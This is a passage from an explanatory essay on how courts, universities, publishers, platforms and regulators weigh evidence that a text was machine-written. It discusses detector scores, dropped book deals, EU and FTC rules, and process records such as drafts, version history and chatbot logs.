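The two schools that have won so far had evidence that anyone could check without skill in judging prose, such as references to books that do not exist. Judges have relied on this kind of evidence against lawyers as well. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. An invented source doesn't prove that a model wrote the surrounding sentences. Someone might ask a chatbot for references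 and write every word herself, which is careless but may be a different offence.

Inconsistent testimony is less reliable evidence. Yang's hearing took place more than three months after his exam, and after that long an honest student may well give different accounts of how they came to write a sentence. Someone who is nervous or speaking a second language may also seem evasive. A panel that already suspects the student can easily take this as confirmation, and a reviewing court will rarely question the panel's conclusion, because judging credibility is the panel's job.

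Newby's victory gives students limited protection from mistaken judgments. If a university let a student bring an adviser, read the results from other detectors and sent the appeal to a different official, but still believed a wrong score, its decision would be much harder to overturn. Fair procedures do help indirectly, since a student with time and an adviser can find drafts, revision histories or an expert, and an official who has not already decided the case is more likely to take them seriously.

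Published rulings also don't show how often accusations are correct, because they involve only students with the money or determination to sue. They omit students who accepted a lower grade and those who cleared their names on campus. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student who had received an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work won her appeal without going to court. Overturned findings like this would be especially useful for estimating how often teachers are wrong, but universities seldom publish them.

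A court may have to consider how accurately people can identify AI text if a case depends on whether the student used AI, rather than on whether the university acted reasonably. Yang's suit against one of his professors may be such a case, because TechSpot describes it as a defamation suit, and a true accusation is not defamatory. Brown reported in February 2026 that some of Yang's lawsuits were still open, without saying which. If the defamation suit reached trial and the professor's side called an expert to say that the exam read like ChatGPT, the judge would have to apply Minnesota's version of the Frye test. The Yale suit could raise the same question under Rule 702 if its remaining claims depend on who wrote the exam.

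## What can publishers, platforms and regulators rely on?

A publisher or agent who doubts an author can act without holding a hearing or meeting a standard of proof. In 2026 two novelists lost major publishing deals after readers said their prose looked machine-made. In both cases, the companies acted only when they faced pressure beyond the readers' complaints.

### Two lost book deals

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for April 2026. According to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), readers had complained for months about its prose and lack of depth. Hachette dropped the novel in March, shortly after the *New York Times* approached the company with evidence of AI use.

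That evidence also came from the text. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that the newspaper had used several detection tools and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. Max Spero, Pangram's founder, ran a test that suggested 78% of the book was AI-generated. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that Hachette investigated and concluded that large portions were AI-generated, but in its public statement the company mentioned only protecting original creative expression.

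Ballard denies using AI and says a friend who edited the book used it without telling her. If that is true, readers were right about some of the wording but wrong about who was responsible for it. Nobody can check her account by studying the prose, because the published sentences would be the same either way. Comparing the file she sent to the editor with the one she got back could settle the question. Ballard said in March that she was pursuing legal action, but there are no reports that she has filed a suit.

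Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, wrote a crime novel called *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. It went to a fourteen-way auction, and Minotaur, part of Macmillan, offered $2 million to $2.5 million for two books, depending on the report. His agent withdrew the manuscript on 29 July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Romans sous soupçon d'IA* (2026).

*You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) lists the complaints about Falade's style: "this, not that" sentences, odd metaphors and flat prose. Falade says a journalist also ran the manuscript through detection software without his consent. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), the software's report counted 18 "not X, but Y" constructions and 46 em dashes. If the report covered a whole novel of, say, 80,000 words, that is about one em dash every 1,700 words, and many novelists use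 far more. Such counts are not evidence until someone compares them with counts from novels known to be written by people.

The other evidence against Falade was what he told his agents. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that another editor raised concerns during the sale, and that the agent, Marc Gerald, said Falade then gave conflicting answers about his use of AI. The agency had not run a detector because it at first found his explanation credible. According to People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026), his agents emailed publishers that they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed. They withdrew the manuscript because they could not show that he had written it, not because they had found that a machine had.

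Falade denies that AI wrote the book. He says he used an openly available model on his own computer for research, for example on the chemistry of disposing of a body, and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. How much his changed answers matter depends on what changed. An author who first says he used no AI and later says he used it for research has contradicted himself, but not about who wrote the sentences. Falade has also said that three Black authors won major deals this year and that all three deals ran into trouble over suspected AI use. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to count how often publishers question other authors. There are no reports that Falade has sued.

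If either author sued, the burden of proof would depend on the claim and the country. In an American defamation case about a matter of public concern, the writer generally has to prove the accusation was false, while in England the accuser has to prove it was true. In a contract dispute, the side alleging a breach usually has to prove it, but an author whose agent withdraws a manuscript before anyone signs may have no contract to enforce.

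Publishers also have a financial reason to act on suspicion alone. American copyright protects only human authorship, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case challenging that rule. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) points out that a publisher could, in theory, pay millions for a book that anyone may copy. In a mixed text the author's own contribution stays protected, so the publisher would need to know which passages came from a model.

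Publishers have responded inconsistently to this kind of evidence. According to Self-Publishing Advice, computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty estimated in a study that a novel by Wolfe, an author with a seven-figure deal at Simon & Schuster, may be 60% AI-generated. The publisher stood by the author.

### Buttons for readers

In July 2026, two platforms made it easier for readers to check or report posts they suspect are machine generated. Substack, which hosts newsletters, announced a partnership with Pangram on 21 July. Readers on the web or an iPhone can now press a button on an eligible post to see a score for whether a person wrote it. LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts as AI-generated slop, meaning low-quality machine content.

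A Substack score goes to a reader who has no duty to be fair to the writer. The reader may unsubscribe or post the score elsewhere, and the writer may never learn why. Illingworth mentions no way to appeal and notes that neither tool comes with a standard of proof. A writer can publish drafts in reply, but that helps only if the people who saw the score also see the drafts.

Even a very accurate detector will produce false accusations when it checks many texts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. If it had the same error rate on newsletters, checking a million human-written posts would produce about 200 false flags.

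Readers can also misunderstand what a score measures. Pangram describes a system that rates how much AI has contributed to a text on a scale from 0 to 1, with labels such as "Lightly AI-Assisted". A score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that the writer cheated. A writer who openly uses a model to correct grammar could accurately be scored above zero without breaking any rule.

LinkedIn's button collects readers' opinions, and most readers' opinions about whether a model wrote a text are little better than guesses. Many reports about one post would not fix this, because readers rely on the same mistaken cues. The reports may still be useful as complaints about dull posts, but they would be weak evidence that a particular member had used a model.

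Magazine and newspaper editors are turning to detectors too. Writers who say that editors falsely accused them often don't know what triggered the result, according to Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*

### What regulators would have to prove

Regulators generally have to prove a violation before they can punish it. In practice, they would rely mostly on other facts to enforce several rules that appear to depend on recognising machine-generated text.

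Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers publishers as well as AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish machine-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that a machine generated it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

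Suppose a reader complains that a news site's unlabelled article about the city's drinking water sounds like ChatGPT. The national authority would first have to establish that a model generated or altered the text. The site could then answer that an editor had reviewed the article, which would make it legal even if ChatGPT had written every word. Analysing the prose cannot show whether an editor reviewed it, so the authority would need the site's editing records or testimony from its staff. A site that relies on the exemption would be wise to keep such records.

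Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. The rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the fake review. A customer who asks ChatGPT to phrase an honest review does not break it. The FTC therefore needs evidence such as purchase records and payments to reviewers. If a business bought the reviews, the FTC must also show that the business knew or should have known they were fake.

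The FTC's 2024 case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, relied on such evidence. The FTC alleged that the tool gave subscribers the means to post false reviews. It cited the detailed reviews the tool wrote from very little input and the number of reviews some subscribers had generated. These facts came from the tool and the company's records, so nobody had to guess a review's origin from its style. The FTC set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

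California took a more direct approach with a law, in effect since January 2026, that requires police reports to disclose when AI wrote all or part of them. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft and a record of who used the tool. A defence lawyer who suspects that AI wrote an unlabelled report can ask for those records instead of hiring an expert on style. But the agency would have no such record if an officer secretly pasted notes into a private chatbot account. California's broader AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI companies to help people identify generated content, covers images, video and audio but not text.

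No penalty under any of these rules appears to have been based on a judgment of style. The FTC has, however, acted against Workado, which advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's April 2025 complaint, the company had trained the model to classify academic writing, and independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. That is close to guessing if half the texts are machine generated. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' accuracy without reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and notify its customers.

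A publisher can ask a detector company what kind of text it tested, which version of the detector it used, and how many human texts it wrongly flagged. The Workado order applies to one seller's advertising, so a publisher can't use it to judge whether another detector works.

### Evidence of how a text was made

Records of the writing process can answer questions that the finished text cannot, but each kind has limits.

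| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | When words entered the document, and whether in small steps or large blocks | Whether the writer copied out a machine's answer by hand, or drafted in another file |
| Dated drafts and notes | That the work developed over time | Whether a model wrote or revised the drafts |
| A prompt or chatbot reply left in the text | That someone used a model on the text | How much of the text it produced, and who used it |
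| Invented sources | That nobody checked the references, probably after using a chatbot | Whether a model also wrote the prose |
| AI markers in a file's metadata | That the file probably passed through an AI tool | What the tool did to the words |
| A provider's logs | The requests, the answers and their dates | Use of other accounts or models |
| A watermark | That a particular company's model produced or heavily edited the wording | Who used the model, and where unmarked text came from |

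Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent, Sara O'Keefe, withdrew her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, in November 2026 after a British publisher's Pangram scan suggested that it might be AI-generated, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing tools, but O'Keefe confirmed the main facts in a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reposted on Substack. Mertens had given O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans. Mertens denies using AI, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, and is taking legal advice.

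O'Keefe wrote that she had learned of the concerns at nine that same morning, which left little time to compare eleven drafts. A careful examiner would check whether a service outside the author's control had recorded the dates, and what changed from one draft to the next. A chatbot can produce eleven versions of a chapter in minutes, but not months of dated changes. The examiner could also run the detector on each draft. If it flagged only the later ones, the cause might be an editor or a correction program, which is what Ballard says happened to *Shy Girl*.

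Illingworth considers version history the strongest record a writer can keep, because nobody can create weeks of edits after an accusation. This is true when an online service sets the timestamps. A determined cheat could still fake a convincing history in advance by typing out a model's answer over several weeks, but this would take much more effort than removing em dashes.

The Quebec publisher Boréal relied on file metadata when it cut ties with the novelist Thelyson Orélien, after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in certain files. The publisher said that it could not establish how AI had been used and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). Such metadata could come from drafting a chapter with a model or from checking its spelling, and publishers may treat those uses very differently.

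A chatbot reply left in a text reveals more. In 2025 readers of the fantasy romance *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* found a sentence in which a chatbot said it had rewritten the passage to match another novelist's style. That proves a model reworked at least one passage. But "rewritten" implies an earlier version, so the sentence doesn't show who first wrote the scene.

Invented facts are easy to check, and they can expose a text that reads well. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that readers found that a chatbot had invented some of the citations and source material in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, an editor describes a freelancer's pitch set in a Stratford branch of Chicken Cottage that does not exist. He noticed the bullet points, bold words and em dashes only when he went back to the pitch after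 finding the story absurd. The freelancer admitted using AI for the pitch but not for his articles. The false detail had given the editor a reason to ask, but neither it nor the admission showed whether the freelancer had used AI for the articles.

### The 3M expert's prompts

The engineer who wrote an expert report for 3M after the Houston explosion had to hand over his ChatGPT logs, so his case shows what complete evidence can establish. The opposing lawyer's impression that one document looked AI-generated would have been a poor basis for asking the judge to exclude the engineer. But it was a good enough reason to ask him about it under oath, which would have taken only a few minutes if he had written the document himself.

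The logs showed much more than any reader could have inferred from the prose. According to 404 Media, he had used ChatGPT to write significant portions of the report and had asked for an outstanding report in defence of 3M's standard of care, with the company 0% at fault. He had therefore settled on the conclusion before the program wrote the analysis. A human ghostwriter with the same instructions would have produced an equally biased report, and no test for machine writing would have detected the bias.

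The logs do not show whether 3M was at fault, which depends on its work on the plant's gas detection system. The engineer gathered the pages himself, so the other side would want to know whether any conversations were missing. Comparing ChatGPT's answers with the report could identify copied sentences, but a sentence that matches no answer might still come from another account or another model. A model that runs on the user's own computer, like the one Falade says he used for research, leaves no log with any company. Providers may erase deleted conversations after a time, so a lawyer who suspects machine writing should ask the other side early on to preserve them.

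Discovery compels the parties in a lawsuit to hand over documents. Publishers can get some of the same evidence without a lawsuit by requiring it in their contracts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hachette Book Group shelves “Shy Girl” horror novel* (2026) reports that Hachette already asks authors to disclose AI use, and Penguin Random House trains its editors to agree on limits with each author. A contract could also state which uses are allowed, require the author to keep drafts and any chatbot conversations, and give her time to produce them before the publisher cancels. Illingworth suggests that writers log the date, the tool, what they asked for, and what they accepted or rejected. A writer could invent such a log, but an editor could check it against the conversations stored in the writer's chatbot account.

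An author who has never used a model has no conversations to show, and an empty account proves little because she could have another one. Her best defence is dated drafts and version history, which she has to start keeping before anyone accuses her.
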